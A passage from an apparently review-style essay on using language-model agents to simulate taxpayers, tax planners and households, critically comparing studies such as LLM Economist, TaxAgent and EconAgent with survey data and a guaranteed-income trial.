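| Kleiner, three brackets | Applied the formula, with elasticities published for real taxpayers | Planner |

Kleiner's baseline was at a disadvantage because the published elasticities describe Americans, not the simulated workers. The formula was not tuned to the simulated economy, unlike the one in the later AI Economist experiments.

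For the first row of the table, the researchers searched around the planner's schedule without using the formula. The result shows that the planner had stopped short of the best tax, but it doesn't really test the formula. Karten and colleagues reply that the Saez method could not have found these schedules alone, since it needed the planner's answer as a starting point. That is a fair argument for using language models to find a rough answer that other methods can improve, but it doesn't support the claim in the abstract.

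### Where the workers' response comes from

Even if the planner had found the best possible tax, it would be best only for workers who respond as the simulated ones do, so where that response comes from matters more than the ranking.

In Kleiner's version the response follows from a formula. A worker's utility is money after tax and rebate minus *c* × *h*^*d*, where *h* is hours and *c* and *d* are numbers that the researcher picks. With skill *s* and a marginal rate of *t*, one more hour brings in *s*(1 − *t*) and costs *c* × *d* × *h*^(*d* − 1) in effort. The worker does best where the two are equal, which gives:

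*h* = [*s*(1 − *t*) / (*c* × *d*)]^(1/(*d* − 1))

When the share kept, 1 − *t*, rises by one percent, the best number of hours therefore rises by 1/(*d* − 1) percent. If *d* is 2, for example, this elasticity is 1. Choosing *d* sets the elasticity, as in the AI Economist's one-step economy.

The prompts then steer the workers towards this answer. Kleiner's workers, citizens of an imaginary "Princetonia", are told to try different hours, find the number that gives the highest utility and stay there. Karten and colleagues use a more directive prompt. In one printed example, the worker is told that cutting its hours lowered its utility, so its hours are too low and it should work more than 10. If the language model had learned from its training text that people with rent to pay rarely cut their hours, a prompt like this would correct that behaviour as if it were a mistake.

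Kleiner tested how well this guidance works in an economy small enough to solve exactly, with two workers and two tax brackets. Checking every combination of rates and hours showed that both workers should choose 60 hours, and that the planner should tax the first bracket at 100% and the second at 0%. The language models came close, though the workers often chose 65 hours. With 100 workers and three brackets, the same search would cover 11^103 combinations, so an approximate method is useful.

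The test confirms that a language model can find the maximum of a given formula, and better models get closer to it. Karten and colleagues found that Llama reached 90.0% of maximum welfare after 5,000 steps, GPT-3.5 Turbo 97.84% and GPT-4o 98.20%. Newer models would probably come closer still, but that would make the workers more like the perfectly rational households in textbooks, and the project's stated aim was to move away from that assumption.

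The personas are the most likely source of a human element in this project, but they also include the worker's opinion of taxes. The entrepreneur's persona includes the sentence "For you, higher taxes feel like a punishment for success", while the teacher regards taxes as a civic duty and thinks the wealthy should pay more. In the simulation, teachers stay satisfied over a wide range of hours, and entrepreneurs become dissatisfied above about 50 hours, where their extra income falls into higher brackets. These responses mostly repeat what the researchers wrote in the personas. One of the example personas is a retired school principal who lives on a pension, although work and the rebate are the only sources of income in this economy.

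An economist who already trusts a particular utility function can still use the method to look for a good tax, and the prompts help with that. But the change in working hours after a tax rise is the output of guided optimisation, so it is not an independent forecast of what people would do.

### Letting the workers vote

Karten and colleagues also let the workers choose the planner. At the end of each tax year, each candidate publishes a platform, and the workers vote on whether to keep or replace the current planner.

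Karten and colleagues describe two runs with elections. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other and held their utility at around 8,000, while the third had about 25% less. The researchers call this a "tyranny of the masses". In a society of 100, a new planner took over almost every year. Welfare jumped when a planner found a good tax schedule and drifted when one did not. Karten and colleagues conclude that elections can do better than a fixed optimal tax, and they write in the abstract that voting adds to the planner's gains.

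Kleiner's results are less encouraging. The thesis compares a fixed planner, an elected planner, and an elected planner with published platforms, each in two populations of 100 workers. When skills were spread evenly, elections with platforms did best, the fixed planner came second, and elections without platforms came last. When skills matched American incomes, the fixed planner did best. Kleiner concludes that no arrangement clearly outperformed the others, but finds it somewhat reassuring that elections did not lower welfare much.

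Each of Kleiner's comparisons rests on a single run per arrangement and population, which is far too few. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) illustrates how many runs a simulated economy can need. It adds a universal basic income to TaxAI, the simulator with trained households from the previous section, and estimates the effect from 44 runs. For one of the government's targets, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth by an estimated 0.024, but the uncertainty range still included zero. Language-model economies may be more or less noisy than this one, and only repeated runs can show which.

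The later *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) ran its elections ten times with each of four language models. It gave 100 simulated households a record of the taxes they had paid and the transfers they had received, and had them vote under five electoral systems. The households voted for parties on a scale from conservative to progressive, and didn't set tax rates. They voted once without knowing how others would vote and again after seeing the totals.

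Under the systems where a vote for a small party may be wasted, the second prompt explains wasted votes, allows tactical voting and names the likely winners. If voters then gather behind the leading candidates, they do so partly because of this guidance. Onami and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison mixes the effect of the poll with the effect of the guidance. Karten and colleagues' majority of two raises a similar doubt. Political theorists have written for centuries about majorities exploiting minorities, and the language model was presumably trained on much of this writing, so it may be reproducing a pattern it learned there.

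### TaxAgent

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives its households more freedom. It simulates 50 households over 120 months using Alibaba's Qwen-turbo model. The simulation resembles EconAgent, an earlier economy of language-model households, but adds a language model as the tax planner.

One simulated household is Adam Mills, a 58-year-old who delivers newspapers in San Antonio. He expects to earn $567.18 this month and has $13,072.25 in savings. The prompt lists his tax rates, the price of essential goods and the interest rate. He answers with two numbers between 0 and 1, one for his willingness to work and the other for the share of his income and savings he wants to spend. Every quarter, the households review their earlier decisions. Prices and wages rise when people want to buy more than is in stock and fall when they want less.

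In TaxAgent, Adam has no utility formula to maximise, and nobody tells him that he is working too little. His response to a tax comes from the language model, which makes TaxAgent a better test of simulated behaviour than *LLM Economist*. The prompt may still influence him slightly, because it includes a monthly reminder to pay attention to the tax rates in case they have changed. Few real workers get such a reminder every month.

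The planner sees the income and wealth of all 50 households, its own past tax rates, and the recent record of equality and productivity. It then sets seven tax rates to build whatever society it considers best. In the example Wang and colleagues print, it had raised the top rate from the US rate of 37% to 45% and left the bottom rate at 10%.

The researchers compared the planner with the American federal rates, a Saez schedule, and an economy with no taxes or redistribution, scoring each on equality times productivity. The planner had no clear lead over the other two tax systems for the first 40 months, but then pulled ahead and stayed ahead. Equality settled between 0.6 and 0.75 under the planner, compared with 0.6 to 0.65 under the American rates. Inflation was about 8%, but lower under the Saez schedule.

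The term "productivity" is misleading here because Wang and colleagues define it as households' average wealth, not how much they produce. A tax that led households to save more could raise the productivity score even if output stayed the same, at least until weaker spending pulled wages down.

The Saez schedule has a more serious problem. It charged lower earners higher rates, which Wang and colleagues blame on Saez's theory. But the formula in their appendix for the full schedule is not Saez's. It reads:

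marginal rate = (1 − *F* + *e* × *z* × *f*) / (1 + *e* × *f*)

Here *z* is a person's income, *F* is the share of people who earn less, *f* is the density of people at that income and *e* is the elasticity. With incomes in dollars, *f* is tiny, so the rate is close to (1 − *F*) + *e* × *z* × *f*. Someone who earns more than 20% of the population would face a rate of at least about 80%, but for someone who earns more than 95% of it, 1 − *F* is only 5%. A higher elasticity also raises the rate, although it should lower it. Saez's formula can produce falling rates too, and Kleiner's version of it gave a very low top rate. But if Wang and colleagues used the formula as printed, their planner outperformed an incorrect formula.

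The economy without taxes had the lowest score, and its unemployment rate exceeded 10%, compared with 2% to 5% under the three tax systems. TaxAgent has no employers who could turn anyone away, so its unemployment rate is the share of work that households do not supply. Households therefore worked less when they kept all their pay than when they paid tax, although taxes are usually expected to discourage work. Prices, wages and rebates also differed between the systems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the response to a tax. Anyone using TaxAgent to set real rates would still need to explain this result first.

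Wang and colleagues call the planner robust because it also did well on two other models, Qwen-max and GPT-4o, although its score with GPT-4o slipped after month 100. These runs are useful for judging the planner, but they provide little evidence about the households, whose responses determine which tax does well.

### Planners with more help

Other researchers have tried to improve the planner by giving it economic theory, a simulator to experiment in, or a different way to write policies.

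In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Framework for Dynamic Macroeconomic Modeling Using Large Language Models*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) use economic theory to guide a planner that sets tax rates and an inflation target each year for an economy of 50 language-model agents. The planner's prompt includes the Laffer curve, on which revenue eventually falls as tax rates rise; the Taylor rule, which links interest rates to inflation; and the Phillips curve, which links inflation to unemployment. In the eighth year, a natural disaster cuts productivity, and unemployment jumps to 20%. After productivity recovers five years later, unemployment falls to 10%, with inflation around 1%.

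Chen and colleagues found this recovery more stable than recoveries in several other simulated economies. The planner's decisions are also easier to follow, because they start from ideas economists know. But if a planner has just been given a description of the Laffer curve, its decisions aren't evidence that the curve should guide taxes.

The planner in *Economic World Model* runs on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It proposes several taxes, tests each in a simulated economy and picks one based on the results. The planner cut taxes when its target was gross domestic product, but chose higher and more progressive taxes when the target was social welfare. With the welfare target, welfare by the final year was 34.4% higher than when the same model set taxes without the simulator, while working hours were 12.4% lower and gross domestic product was 11.1% lower.

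The households in this economy are neural networks, not language models. They were trained to imitate records from an American survey of household spending, so their behaviour has a basis in data. But they poorly predict changes in working hours, the behaviour that matters most for taxes. Their typical error was 94% of the natural spread in those changes, compared with 100% for assuming that every household's hours change by the average amount. The planner can preview a tax's effects in the simulator, but the 12.4% fall in hours depends on one of the simulator's least accurate predictions.

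*Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) has a language model write hospital policy as a short computer program. The system keeps the programs that do well in a simulation, asks the language model to alter them, and repeats. The programs must respect limits on safety and access to care. The same method would suit taxes, since a tax code is already a set of rules with conditions. It could handle exemptions and phase-outs that a list of seven rates can't express, and a lawyer or an official could read the result line by line.

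### The case for a cheap test bed

Kleiner points to the expense and political difficulty of real experiments, and also to disagreement among economists. In a 2019 University of Chicago survey that Kleiner cites, 8 economists agreed and 20 disagreed that a top federal rate of 70% would raise substantially more revenue without lowering economic activity. A simulation that lets both sides try out their assumptions would be useful even if it couldn't show which side is right.

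It would also take little computing time. On eight graphics cards, Karten and colleagues' program runs a step with 100 workers in about four seconds, so a standard run takes a little over three hours. With 1,000 workers, it would take about 17. Adding a new kind of worker or a new goal for the planner only requires rewriting a paragraph of text, whereas a trained network would have to be retrained.

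Karten and colleagues also value the agents' written explanations. A neural network in the AI Economist outputs only a number of coins or a rate, while a candidate in *LLM Economist* says which voters a tax is meant to please. These explanations help readers catch mistakes. For example, one candidate promises a larger rebate for research and a change to a payroll tax credit for start-ups, but neither exists in the simulation, where the planner can only change seven rates. However, the written reasons may not be what produced the chosen rates. TaxAgent lacks such explanations because its prompts ask both the households and the planner not to show their reasoning.

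Karten and colleagues acknowledge many of their study's limits. Workers' skills never change, so nobody retrains or gains experience, and workers adjust to a new tax within the year. The researchers drew ages, jobs and other traits separately, so the combinations of traits only roughly match those in the real population. They also relied on one small language model for the main results.

That last limit may be more serious than it sounds. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, let 100 language-model agents earn wages, run businesses and set prices in a simulated version of Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal. Replacing the language model changed every outcome they measured, while deleting the agents' memories had no detectable effect on any of them. If a tax simulation is as sensitive to the choice of model, a result from Llama-3.1-8B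 reflects that model's behavior at least as much as taxpayers' behavior.

Kleiner accepts that language models do not share all human biases, and that a made-up tax game may be unlike anything in their training text. Kleiner recommends that anyone using the simulation to inform real policy have tax experts check the results and let citizens say how accurately the model represents their preferences.

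## Do simulated households behave like surveyed households?

Part of Kleiner's advice to let citizens judge their simulated counterparts is easy to follow. Governments and universities already survey thousands of households about what they earn, spend and expect, so researchers can put the same questions to simulated households and compare the answers. The first economies of language-model households were tested less strictly, because their designers mainly checked whether the economy as a whole looked right.

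### From monthly choices to an economy

TaxAgent resembles an earlier simulator, *EconAgent* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-3.5 plays 100 American households for 20 simulated years. Each month, a household's prompt lists its age, job, expected wage, savings, latest tax bill and rebate, along with the price of goods and the interest rate. As in TaxAgent, the model answers with one number for the household's willingness to work and another for the share of its money it wants to spend.

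The program uses these answers to simulate an economy. A household with a willingness to work of 0.9 has a 90% chance of working that month. If it does, it works 168 hours at its own hourly wage, and each hour produces one unit of goods. The government taxes wages at the 2018 federal rates and shares the revenue equally. Households then buy goods in random order until they have all had a turn or the stock runs out. Wages and prices rise after a shortage and fall after a surplus, as they do in TaxAgent. A bank resets the interest rate once a year. Every quarter, each household also writes a short reflection on the economy, which carries over into later prompts.

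Li and colleagues tested EconAgent against stylised facts, which are broad regularities in real economic data. Two of these are Okun's law, that unemployment rises when output falls, and the Phillips curve, that wages or prices grow more slowly when unemployment is high. EconAgent reproduced both, with correlations of −0.92 and −0.62 respectively. Two older models with hand-written rules produced the opposite of the Phillips curve. Unemployment mostly stayed between 2% and 12% in EconAgent, but was about 46% in the same simulated economy when households were trained by the AI Economist's method.

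Feng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimCity*, ran this kind of check against a list of seven regularities. Their simulated city has up to 200 households, and language models also run the firms, the central bank and a government that can pay out tax revenue as a basic income. The simulation reproduced all seven regularities, including Engel's law (richer households spend a smaller share of their income on food) and the tendency of job vacancies to fall when unemployment rises. The main patterns also appeared in repeat runs with different random seeds.

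### Why the right pattern is weak evidence

Okun's law holds in EconAgent because of how the program calculates output. Each working household produces the same amount, so real output is a constant times the number of households at work. If unemployment rises from 5 households in 100 to 8, output falls from 95 × 168 units a month to 92 × 168, or by 3.2%. The law would hold just as well if households decided whether to work by flipping a coin every month. The two rule-based models in the comparison by Feng and colleagues, which don't use a language model, also reproduce Okun's law.

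SimCity's rules may also partly explain why its simulated households follow Engel's law. Every household must buy a minimum amount of certain essentials. If food is one of them, its share of spending will tend to fall as income rises, regardless of what the language model has learned about food spending.

The Phillips curve depends more on behaviour. In EconAgent, wages rise when goods run short. If fewer people work, the economy produces fewer goods, so unemployment and wages would tend to rise together unless households cut their spending. The language-model households did spend a clearly smaller share of their money in the year with the highest unemployment than in the year with the lowest. That reaction is sensible, but a one-line rule to spend less when unemployment is high could produce the same curve. So could many other rules, which might imply very different reactions to a tax.

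These patterns also appear in the language model's training data. Li and colleagues simulated the COVID-19 pandemic by adding a sentence to the prompts stating that the federal government had declared a national emergency in March 2020. Unemployment jumped, as it did in reality, but GPT-3.5's training data run to September 2021 and so cover the real jump. Like TaxAgent, EconAgent has no employers, so its unemployed households have chosen not to work. In 2020, millions of Americans lost jobs they wanted to keep, so a government relying on the simulation might wrongly conclude that people needed more encouragement to work.

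Stylised facts are still useful for catching bad simulations. A model that gets the Phillips curve backwards is flawed, and few people would trust one that produces 46% unemployment. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results go no further than reproducing such facts, and that their agents need to react more realistically to small policy changes. Feng and colleagues write that they have not calibrated SimCity with real data and that it does not predict reality.

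Li and colleagues tested whether the simulated households reacted to tax. The previous month's tax bill had a statistically significant relationship with willingness to work for 60 of the 100 households, and the rebate had one for 65. These counts don't show the direction or size of the reactions, so they can't be compared with the elasticities that economists measure.

A stricter test is whether the simulation follows actual history. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Really Mimic Humans?*, gave EconAgent's households the actual US unemployment, inflation and interest rates for each month from April 2020 to December 2021. They compared simulated with actual unemployment using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the months rank in the same order on both measures and −1 when the order is reversed. The correlation was −0.36, so although the simulated economy had passed both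 classic tests, its unemployment tended to be higher in months when actual unemployment was lower.

### Putting survey questions to language models

Liu and colleagues then examined the households, using the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Survey of Consumer Expectations. Every four months, the survey asks roughly 1,100 heads of household about spending and work. The researchers used 24 rounds on each topic from 2016 to 2023, with more than 26,000 answers per topic.

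One question asks people how likely their household's spending is to rise or fall by various amounts over the next year. The other asks how likely they would be to accept a job paying less than 80% of what they expect a typical offer to pay. For each respondent, the researchers wrote a prompt with the person's characteristics, four months of economic data, and the conditions and answer from the previous round. They ran every prompt five times and averaged the answers.

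The table shows how well the simulated answers followed the real ones over time. The income columns show the average result from comparing each income group with its simulated counterpart.

| Model | Spending, everyone | Spending, by income group | Job offers, everyone | Job offers, by income group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.84 | −0.23 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | −0.27 | 0.36 | −0.05 |
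| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.36 | −0.21 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.12 | −0.21 | 0.14 | −0.11 |

GPT-5 followed the national trend in spending plans well, but within income groups the correlation was negative for every model. Splitting people by age, education or home ownership gave correlations close to zero, and the highest was 0.19.

The negative signs are puzzling. The survey has eleven income bands, so each contains only about 100 people per round, and random noise in such small groups should pull a correlation towards zero, not below it. It is also hard to see how the total can move the right way when the groups within it move slightly the wrong way. The safer reading is that the models did not usefully predict how changes in plans differed between rich and poor households, which is a serious gap for studying redistribution between them.

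### When every household gives the average answer

The simulated answers also varied too little. Real spending plans ranged from large cuts to large increases, while each model's answers clustered around a narrow peak. This tendency of a language model to give nearly the same answer for different people is called mode collapse. Liu and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. It ranged from 0.56 for GPT-5 to 1.03 for Gemini. Averaging five answers per person must have narrowed the spread a little, but the researchers' correction, described below, used the same averaging and reduced the divergence to 0.03.

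An example shows why the spread matters. Suppose half of all households spend 60% of any windfall and the other half spend 10%, perhaps because the first half has no savings. A simulation in which every household spends 35% would get the average exactly right but miss the difference between the two groups.

| Who receives 1,000 | Real spending per recipient | Simulated spending per recipient |
|---|---|---|
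| Every household | 350 | 350 |
| Only the first half | 600 | 350 |
| Only the second half | 100 | 350 |

The simulation is accurate for a payment to everyone, so comparing it with national totals would reveal no error. For a payment to the first half, it predicts that each household spends 350, when the real figure is 600. Its error is largest for redistribution. Suppose the government takes 1,000 from each household in the second half and gives it to one in the first, and that people cut back after a loss as much as they spend from a gain. Real spending rises by 500 for each pair of households, because one spends 600 more and the other 100 less, but the simulation predicts no change.

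Part of the cause is the training that makes a language model a helpful assistant. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, tested 45 language models on 20 collections of human answers, including opinion surveys, economic choices and moral dilemmas. The models had to predict how a group's answers would divide among the options. The score is roughly:

score = 100 × (1 − model's error / error of guessing an even split)

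For example, if people split 80 to 20 and the model predicts 70 to 30, the model is off by 10 points and an even split would be off by 30, so the model scores 67. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning raised scores by as much as 40 points on questions where most people agree, but lowered them where answers were spread almost evenly across the options. Tuned models tend to settle on one good answer, which is usually what a user wants but is wrong for a population that disagrees a great deal, as people do about taxes.

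The problem persists in much newer models. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 language models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on 32 prediction tasks built from six American household surveys. One task was to predict whether unemployed people would still be unemployed a month later. Half of them were, but the three leading models predicted it for 94% to 100% of them and failed to identify anyone who stopped looking for work.

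"Still unemployed" may be a reasonable guess for each of these people. If everyone's chance of staying unemployed is a little over half, that guess is the most likely to be right in every case. But in a simulated economy built from such guesses, almost nobody would find a job. A simulation needs answers to vary across households as real answers do, so a model can forecast individuals decently and still produce an unrealistic population.

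### Remembering instead of predicting

A language model may also score well because its training data included the results, which is known as data leakage. Liu and colleagues tested for this by adding the survey date to the prompts. On the spending question, the correlation with real answers was 0.36 with the date and 0.00 without it in rounds before GPT-3.5's training data ended. In later rounds, it was −0.39 with the date and −0.45 without it. The date therefore helped only when the training data could have covered what happened. The later correlations come from only seven rounds, so they are imprecise, but the job-offer question showed a similar pattern. Adding the date raised that question's correlation from 0.15 to 0.71 in the earlier rounds and made little difference in the later ones.

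Including the date made almost no difference for GPT-5, whose overall correlation was 0.83 with the date and 0.84 without it. This does not rule out leakage, because the surveys end in 2023 and a model released in 2025 could have been trained on text about all of those years. The economic data in the prompt can also reveal the date. One printed example includes an unemployment rate of 14.8%, which points to the spring of 2020. Liu and colleagues concluded that they could not separate reasoning from memory in GPT-5, and continued with GPT-3.5.

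Newer evidence is more reassuring about survey records. Huang and colleagues held back survey answers released after 16 February 2026, when the training data of most of their models had already ended, and found no large drop in accuracy on them. They also checked accuracy on 454 records released from July 2026, after Fable 5.1's training data end. One likely reason accuracy did not drop much on the newer answers is that training text covers what the economy did but seldom what a particular household answered. *Economic World Model* avoids the problem by training its household networks only on survey records from 2014 to 2018 and testing them on records from 2020 to 2024.

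Famous experiments carry a greater risk of memorisation, because many articles report their results. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, checked for memorised behaviour by changing the payoffs of the ultimatum game. In the standard game, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. People often refuse offers below about a third. In the altered version, the second player received 40 points for refusing, so refusing earned more than accepting any offer below 40.

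Only one of the twelve models switched from refusing to accepting offers at the right point, and it was the only one trained to reason at length. Another, Qwen3-32B, refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, losing a few points each time. Its threshold matched the human one from the standard game, which no longer made sense under the new payoffs. Three models had no clear threshold in the new game. All twelve are fairly small open models, so the largest current ones may do better. But a transfer policy also changes payoffs, and a simulated household that repeats remembered behavior will fail to account for that change.

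### A repair for simulated households

Liu and colleagues tried to fix these faults without retraining a model. They added to each prompt a short explanation of how the economy is likely to affect that particular household.

First, a language model draws a map of causes that runs from unemployment, inflation and interest rates, through steps such as borrowing costs or expected wage growth, to the household's decision. Each link has a direction and a strength from 0 to 1. A program then searches Google Scholar for each link, reads the abstracts of the five most relevant papers, and drops the link if the research does not support it.

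Next, the language model chooses the two personal characteristics that matter most for each link and scores every category of those characteristics from −1 to 1. The link's strength for a person is its basic strength multiplied by (1 + score) for each characteristic. Suppose the link from interest rates to a shortage of cash has a basic strength of 0.5, and only income matters. If the poorest households score 0.8 and the richest score −0.5, the link's strength is 0.9 for the poorest and 0.25 for the richest. The program finds the strongest route through the map for each person and writes it into the prompt.

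The repair raised GPT-3.5's correlation on spending from 0.36 to 0.86, slightly above GPT-5's. Within income groups, the correlation rose from −0.21 to 0.39 on spending and reached 0.41 on job offers. The distribution of answers also came close to the real one. Removing any part of the method cut the overall spending correlation to between 0.51 and 0.58. In the rerun of EconAgent from 2020 to 2021, the correlation with actual unemployment rose from −0.36 to about 0.4.

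These are large gains for a method that never trained on the survey, but a correlation of 0.39 leaves most of the changes within income groups unexplained. The differences between households also come partly from scores that a language model assigned in advance, much as the workers in Karten and colleagues' simulation got their opinions from their personas. The repair may also reintroduce leakage. GPT-3.5's training data ends in September 2021, but newer models built the map and checked it against papers that could include studies of the later survey years.

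Two economics doctoral students compared the method's explanations with GPT-5's and preferred the method's in 75% to 91% of cases, depending on the household's income. One printed example is less convincing. The explanation is that a 32-year-old homeowner in Nevada will spend more because rising inflation will lead him to expect higher wages, but unemployment was above 10% and inflation had just reached 1%. A better fit with the survey doesn't guarantee that the reasons in the prompt are the real ones, and the reasons matter if a researcher wants to know what the same man would do under a new tax.

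### Does better grounding help?

The other approach is to base simulated households more closely on real ones. Karten and colleagues drew each of their workers' traits separately, which can produce unlikely combinations. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) instead bases each simulated American on one respondent to the University of Michigan's consumer survey, keeping that person's income, circumstances and earlier answers together. The European Union and Japan do not publish such records every month, so their simulated households match only official population totals.

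A short description of a group is not enough for a model to predict its answers accurately. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 out of 100, and ten models did worse than a guess that split people evenly among the possible answers. The leading models scored a further 4.5 points lower on average when they simulated people of a particular income or social standing instead of the whole population. The researchers picked questions on which groups differ most, so this drop is close to a worst case. The models also predicted opinions better than choices. Claude scored 67 on a collection of American opinion polls but only 5.5 on choices between gambles. These models date from early 2025 or before, and larger models did better, so newer models probably score higher.

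Richer information about each person seems to help. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built agents from interviews and surveys with 1,052 Americans. Because nobody answers a long survey identically twice, they compared each agent's accuracy with how consistently the person repeated their own answers. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the agent matches 68%, the agent scores 68/80, or 85%. Bin Tareaf says interview-based agents have the highest reported fidelity, but notes that even they do worse in interactive economic games.

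This is an important weakness because simulated economies consist largely of interaction. Bin Tareaf had groups of four agents play a common-fund game like the one Koster and colleagues used. People usually contribute about half of their points at first and about 15% by the tenth round. Eight of the eleven models with enough data started close to the human level, but none ended close to it. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start. Under a simple hand-written rule, in which players give more when others do, contributions fell from 48% to 7%, which is much closer to the human pattern.

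The agents were also sensitive to irrelevant details. In another game, swapping the order in which the prompt listed the two actions cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Bin Tareaf concludes that societies of such agents can support only exploratory claims. The agents in these games had only basic personas, so the result shows how agents behave without good grounding. It also shows that matching people's first answers is not enough for a simulation that will run for years.

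Giving the model a household's own history produces a modest improvement. HouseholdBench includes past behaviour in the prompt and compares the model's predictions with a forecast that nothing will change. Fable 5.1 reduced the error on numerical questions by 12% compared with that forecast. A conventional statistical method, which combines many small decision trees and is trained separately on each task, reduced it by 19%. Fable 5.1's result is impressive given that it had no such training, and a language model can also answer questions for which no training data exist.

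When a question involves a policy or a shock, the leading models are also more accurate than assuming that households do not react, but they tend to exaggerate the reaction. For example, when households were asked what share of a permanent 10% rise in income they would spend or donate, the median answer was 5%, while the three leading models predicted 30% to 40%.

Training on survey records helps a model with ordinary questions more than with policy questions. Huang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on about 100,000 records and averaged 16 answers per question. On the kinds of question it had trained on, its error was 13% lower than that of a no-change forecast, slightly better than Fable 5.1. The researchers kept the policy questions out of training and report that the improvement carried over to them. The error on those questions did fall, but it was still 13% higher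 than if the model had assumed that nobody reacts. Averaging 16 answers also suits a forecast better than a simulated population, because it removes some of the variation between households.

The largest attempt, *S²-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) from the University of Hong Kong, created 500 million personas from survey data and trained a small model on 2.9 million examples of household finances. On new questions, the model matched people's recorded answers 74.6% of the time. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have scored 71.8%, and all thirteen other models that took the full test scored below that baseline. This measure favours common answers. On one that gives rarer answers equal weight, the trained model had a larger lead over the same baseline, scoring 38.4% against 32.2%. A matched test showed that the model was using people's personal details, since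 its accuracy fell from 74.4% to 71.2% without them and to 69.6% with another person's details.

The model's choices were much less convincing. In one experiment, households could borrow for a large purchase, and the researchers raised both its price and the credit limit by half. Average spending rose by 17,148 yuan when the prompts were in English but by only 1,194 yuan when they were in Chinese, with the same households and the same model. The model was developed from an English one, which may explain the difference, but a user would have no obvious way to know which result to trust. In a larger run with 12 million households, all 2.4 million headed by someone aged 65 or over put off the purchase at both prices, an example of mode collapse. Li, Wang and colleagues say this result needs checking against what older people really buy.

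The researchers also compared forecasts with the recorded spending of 1,060 Chinese urban households around the income tax cut of October 2018. Each forecast combined eight months at the household's previous rate of spending with four simulated months. Their larger model, YN-master-9B, had the smallest average error of the systems they tested, but its error was only 2% lower than the error from assuming that every household's spending stayed the same. It also underestimated average spending by 20%. The researchers could not rule out that some of these households had appeared in earlier training data.

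The simulated responses to the tax cut were less realistic than the forecasts. The cut gave households about 221 yuan more over the simulated months, but YN-master-9B's households reduced their spending by 904 yuan. A smaller model's households increased theirs by 503 yuan, more than twice the amount they received. Textbook-rational households spent about 250 yuan more, although their forecast error was larger than YN-master-9B's. A researcher who chose the model with the best forecasts would have concluded that cutting taxes makes people spend less.

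## Do simulated people respond to cash as real people do?

The Chinese tax cut reached taxpayers across the country at the same time, so nobody knows for certain how those households would have spent without it. Randomised trials of cash payments avoid this problem, so their results are a more reliable check on a simulation than a spending forecast is.

Two teams have given cash to simulated people and compared the results with evidence about real people. In one simulation, with agents modelled on Texans, the recipients spent more and became less depressed. In the other, set in a Nepali town, they kept almost all of the money.

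### A basic income for simulated Texans

*AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator from Tsinghua University that can run more than 10,000 language-model agents. The agents have emotions, needs such as food and company, friends to message and a city to travel through. The economic part, including the monthly choices about work and spending, follows EconAgent.

For the basic-income experiment, the researchers ran this economy twice. In one run, every agent received an unconditional $1,000 a month from step 96. Over the next 24 steps, these agents consumed more than those in the run without payments. They also scored lower on the Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale, a standard questionnaire for people.

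*Exploring Large Language Model Agents for Piloting Social Experiments* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same team, describes what appears to be the same experiment. It reports using 100 agents, all running on Alibaba's Qwen-Plus model, and simulating ten years. Ten years is 120 months, which matches 96 steps plus 24, so each step is probably a month and the comparison probably covers two years.

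Piao and colleagues say these effects are similar to those of a basic-income policy in Texas, and conclude that this validates the simulation's realism. In the abstract of the paper, which the journal *iFuture* published online in July 2026, they still cite the agreement with real experiments as evidence that the simulator captures human behaviour.

### The trial in Texas and Illinois

The "Texas policy" is really a privately funded trial in Texas and Illinois, the OpenResearch Unconditional Income Study. Piao and colleagues cite a paper by Bartik and colleagues on spending and household finances in the trial. Two non-profit organisations made the payments, one in and around Dallas and the other in and around Chicago.

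Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, followed 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 whose household income was at most three times the federal poverty line. From November 2020, 1,000 of them, chosen at random, received $1,000 a month for three years. The other 2,000 received $50 a month, which probably helped keep them answering surveys. Household income averaged about $29,900 a year before the trial, and the larger payment equalled about 40% of that.

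In the January 2026 revision, the payments lowered employment by 4.1 percentage points and recipients' working time by about 1.3 hours a week. They also reduced recipients' own income, excluding the payments, by about $1,800 a year, or 5.4%. Recipients' partners cut their hours by a similar amount. For each dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents. Recipients used much of the extra time for leisure, and the payments did not lead to better jobs.

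These estimates depend partly on the data source. The estimated fall in employment is 2.3 percentage points using surveys alone and 6.6 using state employment records alone. The preferred estimate of 4.1 combines the two and has a 95% range of roughly 1 to 7, so a simulation could agree with the trial without matching 4.1 exactly.

Over three years, each recipient got $34,200 more than someone in the comparison group. Recipients spent most of the extra money on consumption, mainly everyday goods and services. Vivalt and colleagues consider it plausible that recipients ended up anywhere from $2,000 poorer to $5,000 richer in net worth, which would mean they saved at most about 15% of the extra money. A textbook household that knew the payments would end after three years would have saved much more to spread the benefit over later years. Vivalt and colleagues conclude that models of this kind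 do not describe their participants well, so simulated households trained to behave like the textbook household may not respond to cash as real people do.

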